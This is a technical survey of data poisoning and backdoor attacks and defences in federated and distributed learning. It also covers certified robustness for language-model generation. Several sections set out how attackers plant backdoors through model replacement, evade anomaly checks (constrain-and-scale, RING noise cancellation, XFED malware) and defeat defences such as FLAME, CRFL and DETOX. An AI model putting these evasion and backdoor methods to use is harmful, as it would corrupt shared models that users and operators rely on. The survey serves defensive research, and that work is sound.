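Suppose a batch has 100 examples and training limits each one's gradient for some parameter to between −1 and 1. An attacker who controls five examples can move the average gradient by at most 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter ends up within 0.01 of its normal value after the first step. In the second step, the honest gradients are also uncertain because they depend on parameters the attacker may have changed. The ranges of possible parameter values grow with every step and eventually become too wide to be useful.

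This method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and produces one model instead of hundreds. It worked best with large batches and few passes through the data. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues updated the last part of a small network to recognise an additional eye disease in retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. About 600 wrong labels per batch were enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to that of the original network, which had not been trained on the disease.

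The limit on the attacker applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. On MNIST, the method never did better than Levine and Feizi's vote, although that vote used 3,000 models.

Part of the problem is how the ranges are calculated. Suppose that a parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient equals its own value, and the step size is 0.1. The step multiplies the parameter by 0.9, so the range narrows to between 0.81 and 0.99. Ordinary interval arithmetic treats the parameter and its gradient as unrelated, so it subtracts the largest possible step from the smallest value and the smallest step from the largest value. This gives a wider range, from 0.79 to 1.01.

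Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, avoid this by calculating the exact range after each step. They tested the method on a toy problem with two interlocking half-circles of points, where the attacker could move every coordinate of every training point by up to 0.01. Its certified accuracy was 81.4 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent for Sosnin and colleagues' method and 71.5 per cent for an earlier one.

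This precision takes a lot of computation, because each training step requires solving two optimisation problems for every parameter. Even on tiny networks, the solver explored between four and 174,552 branches in the first two steps alone. The method is hardly practical for a model with a million parameters.

Lorenz and colleagues also applied it to a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had skipped the mental health questions. They proved that the missing answers could not affect 98.6 per cent of the model's predictions. But only 56.3 per cent of the model's predictions were correct, so many of the stable ones were wrong.

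### Exact certificates for changed labels

The voting certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote. This is often too pessimistic, especially when the attacker can change labels but not images. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels must be changed to switch each model's vote, then find the fewest changes that would alter the overall result.

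Suppose ten models vote, with eight for one label, one for another and one for a third. An attacker must switch four votes to change the winner, so the ordinary certificate covers only three changed labels. If each model withstands 19 changed labels and switches its vote at the 20th, the attacker must change 80 labels, and the new certificate covers 79.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues count the labels for one model by using the fact that a very wide neural network behaves like a much simpler model. With strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Suppose the two possible labels count as +1 and −1, the sum is +10, and the largest positive contributions are 2 each. Changing one of those labels lowers the sum by 4. Two changes leave it at +2 and a third makes it negative, so the prediction can withstand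 up to two changes.

On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image withstood 219 changed labels with ten groups and 173 with 1,000 groups. Without splitting, the method certified some images against up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2 per cent of the training data, whereas Levine and Feizi had certified none beyond 500. Splitting the data into many groups may therefore lose some of the robustness that a single model has.

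The comparison between ten and 1,000 groups uses the same type of network. Levine and Feizi's version for changed labels, which lets every model learn from all the images and splits only the labels, did better with 1,000 groups. According to Gosch and colleagues, it certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

The new certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from that of an infinitely wide network by at most the order of ln(w)/√w, which is about 0.09 for 10,000 units, ignoring constant factors. The CIFAR-10 network was also very simple, with one hidden layer on top of features that a larger network had learned without labels.

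The improvement doesn't apply to malicious clients in federated learning. A client that sends its own update doesn't need to change labels, and if the group averages its clients' updates, it can control the group's model.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If several models vote on each token, certifying each vote separately would produce false certificates. An attack that changes the third token also changes the text the models read before voting on the fourth, so the original count for the fourth no longer applies.

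Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify a phrase by using the weakest certificate among its tokens. If three tokens can withstand 40, 25 and 60 poisoned examples, the phrase can withstand 25. They also certify that an attack cannot produce a particular harmful phrase. This is often easier than guaranteeing that the output stays the same, and it is more useful when many wordings would be harmless.

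The largest test used 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters, each adapted to choose among 150 software tools using a different 100 of the 50,000 training examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to change the system's choice of tool. With 500 models, 249 is almost the maximum possible.

The system chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before this training. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, against 0.3 seconds for a single model. Adapting only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast but reduced its accuracy to 54 per cent and its median certificate to 163 examples.

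The certificate covers only the 50,000 examples used for this final training. All 500 copies start from the same model, so poison in that model's original training text could give every copy the same flaw, and the vote would not correct it.

Certificates for longer answers were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 groups to train models with one to four billion parameters on human preferences between answers. An ordinary vote guaranteed that one poisoned example would leave about the first six tokens of an answer unchanged. With nine, the guarantee covered half a token or less on average. Certificates against particular harmful answers were stronger, covering about the first 20 to 25 tokens on average with one poisoned example and about eight or nine tokens with nine examples.

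They also tried an existing attack that poisons 10 per cent of the preference data, far more than any certificate from 20 groups could cover. It succeeded up to 49 per cent of the time against a single model, but at most 6 per cent against the vote. Voting can evidently help against much more poisoning than its certificate covers, although this attack was not designed to defeat a vote.

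## Backdoors against clipping and noise, 2018 to 2026

Voting among many models can rule out a backdoor, but the server has to train and store hundreds of models. Other researchers have tried to keep backdoors out of a single shared model, mainly with clipping and random noise.

A bound on bias doesn't prevent backdoors, because a backdoor needs only a small change that hardly affects ordinary inputs. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a green car, and one parameter matters only for green cars. An attacker who shifts that parameter by 0.01 per round moves it by 3 in 300 rounds. If the model then labels every green car as a bird, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points.

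Honest training barely reverses the attacker's change. If each green car produces a gradient of 1, the average gradient over all pictures is 0.0001. With a step size of 0.1, honest clients move the parameter back by 0.00001 per round, a thousandth of the attacker's shift. A theorem guaranteeing that the aggregate stays within 0.01 of the honest average would hold in all 300 rounds.

### Model replacement

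Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a single round. The attacker takes the shared model G and trains it on a mixture of correctly labelled and backdoored examples. The result is a model X that does its normal job well but also contains the backdoor. If the server averages the updates of m clients, the attacker sends

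m · (X − G)

Late in training, the honest updates roughly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to X. The method, called model replacement, exploits the same weakness of averaging that Blanchard and colleagues described, but the attacker chooses a target that nobody will notice.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, one attacker brought the model to 100 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task in one round. In the word-prediction task, eight malicious participants out of 80,000 achieved 50 per cent backdoor accuracy. An attacker who only poisoned training data needed 400 participants to do the same.

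Bagdasaryan and colleagues also designed a method, "constrain-and-scale", to evade servers that check for unusual updates. The attacker adds a penalty to its own training loss for looking unusual, so that training produces a backdoored model that passes the check. Many servers couldn't run such a check because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

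Plain averaging has no robustness theorem for this attack to contradict. Krum has one, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack stronger. Krum returns a single client's update, so if it picks the attacker's, the backdoored model replaces the shared one without any scaling. Krum's theorem assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is not true of phone users, and even under that assumption it doesn't rule out backdoors.

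### Clipping and a little noise

The simplest defence against model replacement is to clip each update to a maximum length. Suppose ten clients take part in a round and the attacker's target model X is at distance 1 from the global model G. To replace G with X, the attacker has to send an update of length 10, because the server averages the ten updates. If the server clips every update to length 1, the attacker moves the model only a tenth of the way to X.

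*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) proposed clipping client updates and adding a small amount of Gaussian noise. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this combination mitigates backdoors that rely on model replacement. The defence takes little computation and reduces accuracy only slightly, but the 2019 paper gave no provable guarantee.

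The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that attackers can adapt by keeping their updates within the permitted length. In the example, they would need about ten rounds instead of one, or ten times as many malicious clients, if honest training did not undo their progress between rounds. Clipping therefore relies on honest training to undo that progress.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

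Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) challenged that expectation in *Attack of the Tails* by placing backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely have, such as an unusual style of handwriting. These clients have almost no examples that would correct the mistake, so the attacker can insert the backdoor gradually with small updates.

They also proved that such backdoors are hard to exclude in principle. The argument starts from evasion attacks, in which a small change r to an input x makes a finished model give the wrong answer. The first layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. If the attacker changes the weights to

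W′ = W + (W r xᵀ) / ‖x‖²

then W′x = W(x + r). The new model treats the unaltered input x exactly as the old one treated the altered input. The change in the weights is small when r is small compared with x, and it has no effect on inputs at right angles to x. A model that resisted every small backdoor of this kind would therefore also have to resist evasion attacks, which is a famous unsolved problem.

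Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can decide in general whether a network contains a backdoor. Gradient-based methods also miss a backdoor that affects a small enough share of inputs.

The first of these results shows that suitable weights exist, but not that an attacker can get them past a particular defence. The second is about the networks that are hardest to check, and ordinary ones may be easier. In practice, noise helped against rare-input backdoors but also lowered normal accuracy, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Privacy My Cloak*.

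### How noise can give a guarantee

Noise can hide the difference between a clean model and a poisoned one. The server can make many copies of the final model, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of each copy, and take a majority vote on their predictions. If 97.7 per cent of the copies predict one label, that label keeps its majority as long as the attack has moved the model by less than 2σ, whatever the direction.

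For the same protection, a larger model needs a longer noise vector. With a million parameters, the vector has a length of about 1,000σ, 500 times the largest shift it protects against. A little noise protects against only tiny shifts, but adding a lot may stop the model from working.

FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published in 2022, tries to get by with less noise by first weakening the attack. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Breaking State-of-the-Art Poisoning Defenses to Federated Learning*:

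1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, groups updates with similar directions, and keeps only a group that contains more than half of the clients.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length.
3. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise.

FLAME is designed to estimate how much noise is enough to eliminate backdoors. The estimate depends on its first two steps, because a malicious update that gets through them can still push the model in a harmful direction.

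CRFL gives a certificate for each prediction. In every round except the last, the server clips the whole model's parameter vector to a maximum norm and adds noise. After the last round, it only clips the vector. CRFL then makes noisy copies of this single trained model, which vote on each test input. If the vote is too close for the sample of copies to identify the leading label reliably, CRFL gives no answer.

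The certificate guarantees that a prediction would stay the same if the trigger, the mark that activates the backdoor, were below a certain size. A smaller trigger changes the poisoned examples less, so training on them moves the model less, and the noise can hide the difference. The size limit depends on how many clients are malicious, how much of their data they poison and how long training lasts.

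Xie and colleagues assume that the malicious clients all attack in the same round and behave honestly in every other round. They also assume that these clients train normally on the poisoned data and then multiply the result by a fixed factor. Their theorem therefore does not cover a client that sends an arbitrary vector.

Stopping even ordinary backdoors can require enough noise to make a model much less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against an attack called F3BA at several noise levels. With enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds, the model lost nearly half its normal accuracy. This result does not contradict CRFL's theorem, but it did not bear out the hope that a tolerable amount of noise would stop real attacks.

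### Differential privacy as a certificate

Differential privacy leads to a certificate that doesn't depend on the trigger or on what the attackers do. It limits how much any one client can influence the outcome of a randomised procedure, such as training with noise. If one client's contribution changes, then for every possible set of outcomes

new probability ≤ e^λ · old probability + δ

Smaller values of λ (usually written ε in papers on privacy) and δ mean stronger privacy. With λ = 0.63, e^λ is about 1.9, so an outcome's probability can rise from 10 per cent to at most 19 per cent, plus δ. Someone who sees the trained model therefore can't learn much about any one client.

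The server clips each update and adds Gaussian noise to the sum, which limits how much any one client can affect the model. This limit also applies to a malicious client, because the server clips its update too, whatever it contains. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this limit to certify predictions.

Let A be the model's average confidence in its leading label, taken over many training runs with different noise, and let B be its average confidence in the runner-up. One malicious client can lower A to no less than (A − δ)/e^λ and raise B to no more than e^λ · B + δ. The leading label stays ahead if the first number is larger than the second, which gives the condition

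A > e^(2λ) · B + (1 + e^λ) · δ

With k malicious clients, the factor e^λ becomes e^(kλ), and the allowance δ grows at a similar rate. The table shows the worst the attackers could do according to these bounds when A is 0.99, B is 0.01, λ is 0.63 and δ is 0.0029.

| Malicious clients | Lowest confidence in the leading label | Highest confidence in the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
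| 2 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

A prediction made with 99 per cent confidence is thus safe against three malicious clients but not four. The general condition is

k < 1/(2λ) · ln[ (A(e^λ − 1) + δ) / (B(e^λ − 1) + δ) ]

Confidence appears only inside the logarithm, so making the model more confident helps very little. Even with A = 1 and B = 0, the limit for these privacy settings is about 4.5 clients.

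Xie and colleagues trained a model with 200 clients to tell handwritten zeros from ones, one of the easiest tasks available, and it was 97 per cent accurate. With λ = 0.63, the best value they found, they could certify predictions against at most about four malicious clients, or 2 per cent of the total.

Stronger privacy does not always improve the certificates, because a lower λ slows the decay in the table but requires more noise, which makes the model less confident to begin with. The best λ was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for telling positive tweets from negative ones. When clients had unequal data, the model was less accurate and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

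The condition is stricter than necessary when there are only two labels. It allows for attackers lowering A and raising B independently, which is impossible when the two confidences add up to 1. It is enough to check that B stays below one half. With the same privacy settings, this weaker check would raise the limit for a perfectly confident model from four clients to seven, though the exponential decay would remain.

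Estimating the averages A and B also requires many models. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 in their experiments, and each one uses up more of the clients' privacy. By their own accounting, the λ for all 1,000 is 1,000 times that of a single model, which leaves no meaningful privacy. A server that trains just one model avoids this extra loss but can't calculate a reliable certificate. By comparison, *FLCert* certified most MNIST images against attacks by 10 per cent of clients.

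If the server is honest and the number of malicious clients stays within the limit, though, this certificate covers far more attacks than CRFL's. It holds no matter what those clients send in each round, so no future attack can invalidate it.

### Attacks designed for the newer defences

By 2024, several defences had held up against the backdoor attacks that researchers usually tested. Yang and colleagues then designed attacks against four of these defences. The attacker mixes more and more of an honest update into a backdoored one until the result meets the distance limit used in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack.

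To evade FLAME, the attacker uses angles instead of distances and keeps the update short enough to avoid clipping. A group containing more than half of the clients can include attackers, but FLAME's first step assumes it cannot. For example, if 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a group of 51 can contain all 20.

The second target was the tightest-group rule, now combined with momentum. The third, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from earlier rounds and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. The next table shows the backdoor's success rate, in per cent, when a fifth of the clients were malicious. The older attack, DBA, splits the trigger into pieces, one for each malicious client. "Informed" attackers knew the defence and the honest updates, and "uninformed" ones knew neither.

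| Defence and attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, older attack | 19 | 27 | 43 |
| FLAME, new attack, uninformed | 74 | 63 | 86 |
| FLAME, new attack, informed | 96 | 79 | 93 |
| Tightest group, older attack | 1 | 5 | 68 |
| Tightest group, new attack, uninformed | 45 | 80 | 78 |
| Tightest group, new attack, informed | 99 | 81 | 89 |
| FLDetector, new attack, uninformed | 100 | 84 | 73 |

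Normal accuracy hardly changed in any of these tests. The tightest-group rule resisted smaller groups of attackers on Fashion-MNIST. Even informed attackers succeeded only 1 per cent of the time when a tenth of the clients were malicious. FLAME was easier to defeat. Informed attackers succeeded 61 per cent of the time on the same dataset when they controlled only 2 per cent of the clients.

These defences failed for different reasons. The theorem for the tightest-group rule with momentum limits the gradient on honest data, and a backdoored model can satisfy that limit. FLDetector failed because it relies on malicious clients being less predictable than honest ones, and under the new attack all clients received similar suspicion scores. FLAME's grouping failed in the same way, and its estimate of the noise needed failed with it, since the noise did not eliminate the backdoor in these tests.

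The fourth target was centred clipping, and here the attackers aimed to reduce accuracy. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, informed attackers cut it from 84 to 40 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and from 66 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10. But Yang and colleagues describe a version that clips around zero and omits momentum. The original method clips around the previous aggregate, and its convergence theorem requires momentum, so these experiments barely test that theorem. They do show that a loose clipping threshold is dangerous. If honest gradients have length 1 and the threshold is 10, one malicious client can cancel ten honest ones.

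A fuller version of the paper, *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), adds a test of CRFL. On every dataset, CRFL certified no predictions against triggers with a norm above 0.0035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record is one shade of grey out of 256 in a single pixel, which has a norm of 0.0039. The certificates therefore didn't cover any change that such a file can record.

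This test did not contradict CRFL's theorem either, because a certificate that covers almost nothing is still valid. However, the test may have broken the theorem's assumption that the attacker acts in only one round. Yang and colleagues found that shorter training gave larger certificates because, they explain, the attack is then less persistent. This suggests that their attackers acted in many rounds.

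### Hiding behind privacy noise

The privacy certificate against malicious clients depends on an honest server adding the noise. Many systems are designed for people who don't trust the server, so each client adds noise to its own gradients before sending them. A malicious client in such a system can omit the noise or choose its own.

Li and colleagues first tried two simple strategies. In one, attackers add the same noise as everyone else, which makes them hard to detect but weakens the backdoor. In the other, they add no noise, which makes the backdoor strong, but some defences can detect that their updates look different.

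The RING attack combines the advantages of the two. Each malicious client draws random noise, and the group subtracts the average of these draws from each one. Suppose four attackers want to shift a parameter by 1, and they draw 5, −3, 2 and 0. The average is 1, so the adjusted values are 4, −4, 1 and −1. The attackers then add the shift and send 5, −3, 2 and 0. Each value looks like ordinary noise, but the average is exactly 1.

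The main experiments had 30 clients in each round, six of them malicious, and the clients held unequal data. The table shows the backdoor's success rate on MNIST as a percentage. A model without a backdoor would score about 10 per cent. MESAS and FreqFed look for statistical patterns in the updates, while DeepSight and FLShield examine how the updated models behave.

| Defence | Attackers add normal noise | Attackers add no noise | RING |
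|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSight | 96 | 11 | 100 |
| MultiKrum | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| FLAME | 69 | 11 | 100 |
| MESAS | 80 | 100 | 98 |
| FreqFed | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| FLShield | 82 | 92 | 100 |

Across four datasets and all six defences, RING succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 58 per cent for attackers who added normal noise and 52 per cent for those who added none.

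MultiKrum kept 97 per cent of the attackers' updates and only 42 per cent of the honest ones, probably because subtracting the average makes the attackers' noise slightly smaller. With six attackers, its variance is five sixths of the normal amount. If noise makes up most of each update, the squared distance from a RING update to an honest one is about 8 per cent less than that between two honest updates. In a model with many parameters, random fluctuations in these distances are much smaller than 8 per cent, so the attackers reliably get better scores.

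The same property could expose the attackers. Li and colleagues describe the difference in variance as subtle, but a server that knows how much noise to expect could detect it by measuring the length of each update, at least if all clients hold similar amounts of data. The attackers could respond by drawing larger noise, but they would still have to make it cancel. Their noise vectors would therefore point slightly away from one another, whereas independent noise vectors in a large model are almost exactly at right angles. With only two attackers, the noise vectors are exact opposites, and MESAS cut RING's success to 4 per cent.

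RING also needs honest clients to add enough noise to conceal its malicious updates. When clients used a weaker privacy setting (λ = 10 instead of 5), its success rate fell to between 11 and 14 per cent against MultiKrum, FLAME and FreqFed, but stayed above 98 per cent against the other three defences.

RING leaves the honest clients' privacy intact, so no privacy theorem failed. It does violate an assumption behind one of Xie and colleagues' certificates, that even attackers add noise as instructed. That certificate covers poisoned examples rather than malicious clients. Otherwise the attack mainly refutes the expectation that privacy noise and robust aggregation would reinforce each other.

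Li and colleagues tried several countermeasures. Randomly discarding some updates reduced normal accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success. When the server added strong noise of its own, RING's success rate fell from 99.9 to 42 per cent, but the model's accuracy fell from 88 to 11 per cent, about as good as guessing.

A trusted server could instead add all the noise itself, which would leave the attackers nothing to imitate. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, calculated what this costs. Any algorithm that protects each client's privacy and tolerates f malicious clients must, on some problem, leave a squared gradient of at least the order of

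(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · ln(1/δ) / (λ² · (n − f)²)

where G² measures the differences between honest clients. The first term is the familiar cost of malicious clients and the second is the cost of privacy. Attackers raise the privacy cost only by a factor of 1 + f/n, which is less than 1.5.

The privacy term can be very large. With 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, a million parameters, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001, the first term is 0.1G² and the privacy term is about 50G², ignoring constant factors. Reducing the privacy term to the size of the first would take more than 20,000 honest clients. Xiang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound for strongly convex losses. Their convergence theorem, like the earlier ones, doesn't rule out backdoors.

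## How strong attackers are in practice, 2019 to 2026

Every guarantee described so far assumes some limit on the attacker, usually a cap on the number of malicious clients. Researchers tend to test defences against large numbers of attackers. In the HIDRA experiments, for example, a fifth of the clients were malicious. If real attackers control only one client in 10,000, these tests are much harsher than reality. However, some guarantees cover less than they seem to if attackers can choose which machines to take over.

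### The price of controlling phones

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on poisoning has assumed unrealistic attackers. Its example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. An attacker who wanted to control a quarter of its clients would need 250 million Android phones. The team included Google researchers and the designers of the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks.

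By one estimate, an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's software. These figures come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measurements of real attacks.

An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them. At that price, controlling 0.01 per cent of Gboard's clients would cost $2.5 million, and controlling a quarter would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could probably make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer could reach a much larger share of the phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

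The argument is convincing for ordinary criminals. It is weaker for governments, which could easily afford $2.5 million, or ten times that.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professional security make model poisoning unlikely in small federations of banks or hospitals, but they didn't test the attack in this setting. One compromised hospital out of 50 would be 2 per cent of the clients, 200 times the maximum share of compromised clients they assume for phones.

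### Whether plain averaging is enough

In the experiments with many clients, the server picked 25 or 50 at random each round. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the server simply averaged the updates.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
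| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST. Elsewhere it gives a loss of about 2 percentage points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the established view that a single malicious client can ruin it. However, they record the highest accuracy the model reaches at any time during training. Their model-poisoning attack on averaging multiplies the malicious update by up to 10²⁰, so the model becomes useless as soon as the server picks a malicious client. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of clients malicious, this happens after 200 rounds on average, and the chance of it happening within the 500 rounds of training is about 92 per cent. The last column therefore probably shows the accuracy reached before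 the attack rather than robustness to it.

A server could test each new model and return to the previous one after a failure, losing only about one round in 200. Such rollback is itself a defence, however, and it works only while rounds are small. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that production systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious, 39 per cent of rounds that size would include at least one attacker.

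Their evidence for simple defences is much stronger. Norm-bounding, which clips each update before averaging, kept the accuracy loss to 1 percentage point or less in the realistic range. In most settings the loss stayed below 1 point even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean did no better in the realistic range, although they have convergence theorems and norm-bounding had none. On FEMNIST with 10 per cent of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding.

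The small shifts that clipping allows can still add up. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious, norm-bounding lost just under 5 points of accuracy, while MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost none. But norm-bounding needs far less computation than MultiKrum, which has to compare every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients.

Limiting how much data each client contributes also helped defend against poisoning. The strongest data-poisoning attacks gave each malicious client 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, compared with about 20 examples for an honest client on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. On these two datasets, attackers with 1,000 times the normal amount of data did negligible harm when they controlled at most 1 per cent of clients.

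These results all concern untargeted attacks. A backdoor needs far fewer malicious clients, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested one with eight attackers among 80,000 participants, or 0.01 per cent. Norm-bounding would have made their attack harder, but attackers can still slowly insert backdoors on rare inputs despite clipping. There is therefore a good case for simple defences against attacks on overall accuracy, but they remain unproven against backdoors.

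### Stronger attacks and fewer assumptions

Later work has mostly responded with new attacks or broader tests. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that earlier research may have overstated the threat, but write that existing defences "should not be regarded as secure". Their attack, Trapsetter, searches for a poorly performing model close to the current one and steers training towards it. It reduced accuracy by a further 8 to 10 per cent compared with other attacks. Stronger attacks increase the damage each malicious client can do without making such clients easier to obtain.

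Random selection of clients can also weaken a defence. If a fifth of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients, at least half of the ten are malicious in about 3 per cent of rounds. Theorems that assume an honest majority don't apply in those rounds. In *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by having every client take part in every round. They ran about 1,500 trials with six defences and six attacks, and concluded that earlier studies may have overrated defences because they tested too few settings. If only 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious, attackers would practically never get half the places in a round, so random selection can protect a system with millions of phones.

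Researchers still disagree about what to test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences because most papers had tested their own defence against only a few attacks. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, complain that studies differ so much in their datasets, attacks and measures that it is hard to judge how relevant the studies are to real systems.

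Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, answer the cost argument more directly. Most model-poisoning attacks require malicious clients to share information and agree on an update. With a million clients, a fifth of them malicious, the attacker would have to coordinate 200,000 devices in every round, and firewalls might notice the traffic. Mouri and colleagues remove this step. Malware infects the phones and then acts alone on each one:

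1. It computes an honest update from the phone's own data.
2. It adds a shift in a direction fixed in advance.
3. It chooses the size of the shift by looking at how the shared model has changed in earlier rounds.

The malware works without knowledge of the server's aggregation rule or access to any other client's update. In tests on six datasets, it got past eight defences and did more damage than six older attacks.

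The phones still coordinate in one sense, because they all run the same program and can push in the same direction. Mouri and colleagues count this as prior knowledge, not collusion. Attacking without collusion is easier, since no control server has to stay online and investigators who find one infected phone can't trace the others through it. The theorems allow malicious clients to collude, so they also cover clients that don't.

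The attack removes only the work of coordinating the phones, so the attacker still has to infect them. Mouri and colleagues point to successful malware such as Triada, which took control of Android phones. Others have proposed running fake clients on emulators, which would be cheaper still if the service didn't check that its clients were real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that the service would check.

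### When the attacker chooses the machines

Some guarantees also depend on which machines are malicious. This matters most in a data centre, where the server owns the training data and can give the same work to several machines. If most of them return the same gradient, the server accepts it. Draco, a 2018 method that corrects false gradients exactly, needs 2f + 1 copies of each calculation to withstand f malicious machines. Withstanding five malicious machines would therefore take 11 times as much computation in training.

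*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) uses fewer copies and lets a few false gradients through. The server divides the machines into random groups of r, and every machine in a group computes the same gradient. Each group votes, and a robust rule then combines the results. An attacker needs a majority within a group to corrupt its vote, so few groups will be corrupted if the malicious machines end up in random groups.

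The theorem states that if the malicious fraction ε is below some constant, the expected number of corrupted votes is at most of the order of

ε^((r−1)/2) · f/r

If each group has r machines, with r at least 3 + 2 · log₂ f for f malicious machines, then the number of corrupted votes is at most 1 + 2 · ln(1/δ) with probability 1 − δ, however many machines there are. For 1,024 malicious machines, groups of 23 keep the number of corrupted votes to six or fewer with 95 per cent probability.

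The proof applies when the malicious machines are fixed before the groups are drawn at random. If the attacker instead sees the groups before choosing which machines to take over, 1,024 machines can corrupt 85 votes instead of six, because 12 machines are enough to control a group of 23.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *ByzShield*, tested this kind of attack on 25 machines in five groups of five. Nine malicious machines, placed three to a group, corrupted three of the five group votes, or 60 per cent. With random placement, they would have corrupted 23 per cent on average. The malicious machines sent reversed gradients, a fairly weak attack, but the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier stayed at 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

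This experiment let the attacker choose which machines to corrupt and also used more attackers than the DETOX theorem allows. According to Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, the theorem needs the malicious fraction ε to be below 1/40, which for 25 machines means no attackers at all. Even an attacker who chooses the machines can corrupt at most a fraction 2ε of the votes, because corrupting the vote of a group of r machines takes more than r/2 of them. With ε below 1/40, that is less than 5 per cent of the votes, which the robust rule in the next stage might well cope with. Choosing the machines invalidates the theorem's count of corrupted votes, but the large number of attackers also contributed a lot to the collapse.

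ByzShield spreads the work so that no small set of machines controls much of it. In one arrangement, the server splits each batch into 25 pieces and gives five pieces to each of 15 machines, so that three machines compute each piece. The server assigns the pieces using Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, so that any two machines share at most one piece. Two malicious machines can therefore outvote an honest one on at most one piece, or 4 per cent of the batch. In DETOX, two malicious machines in the same group of three corrupt a fifth of the batch.

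For this type of arrangement, with l pieces per machine and r copies of each piece, f attackers can corrupt at most

2f² / (r + (r − 1) · f/l)

pieces. The table shows the exact worst case for 15 machines, as a percentage of the batch, which Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy found by trying every possible choice of malicious machines.

| Malicious machines | ByzShield | DETOX grouping | No repeated work |
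|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 40 | 33 |
| 6 | 48 | 60 | 40 |
| 7 | 56 | 60 | 47 |

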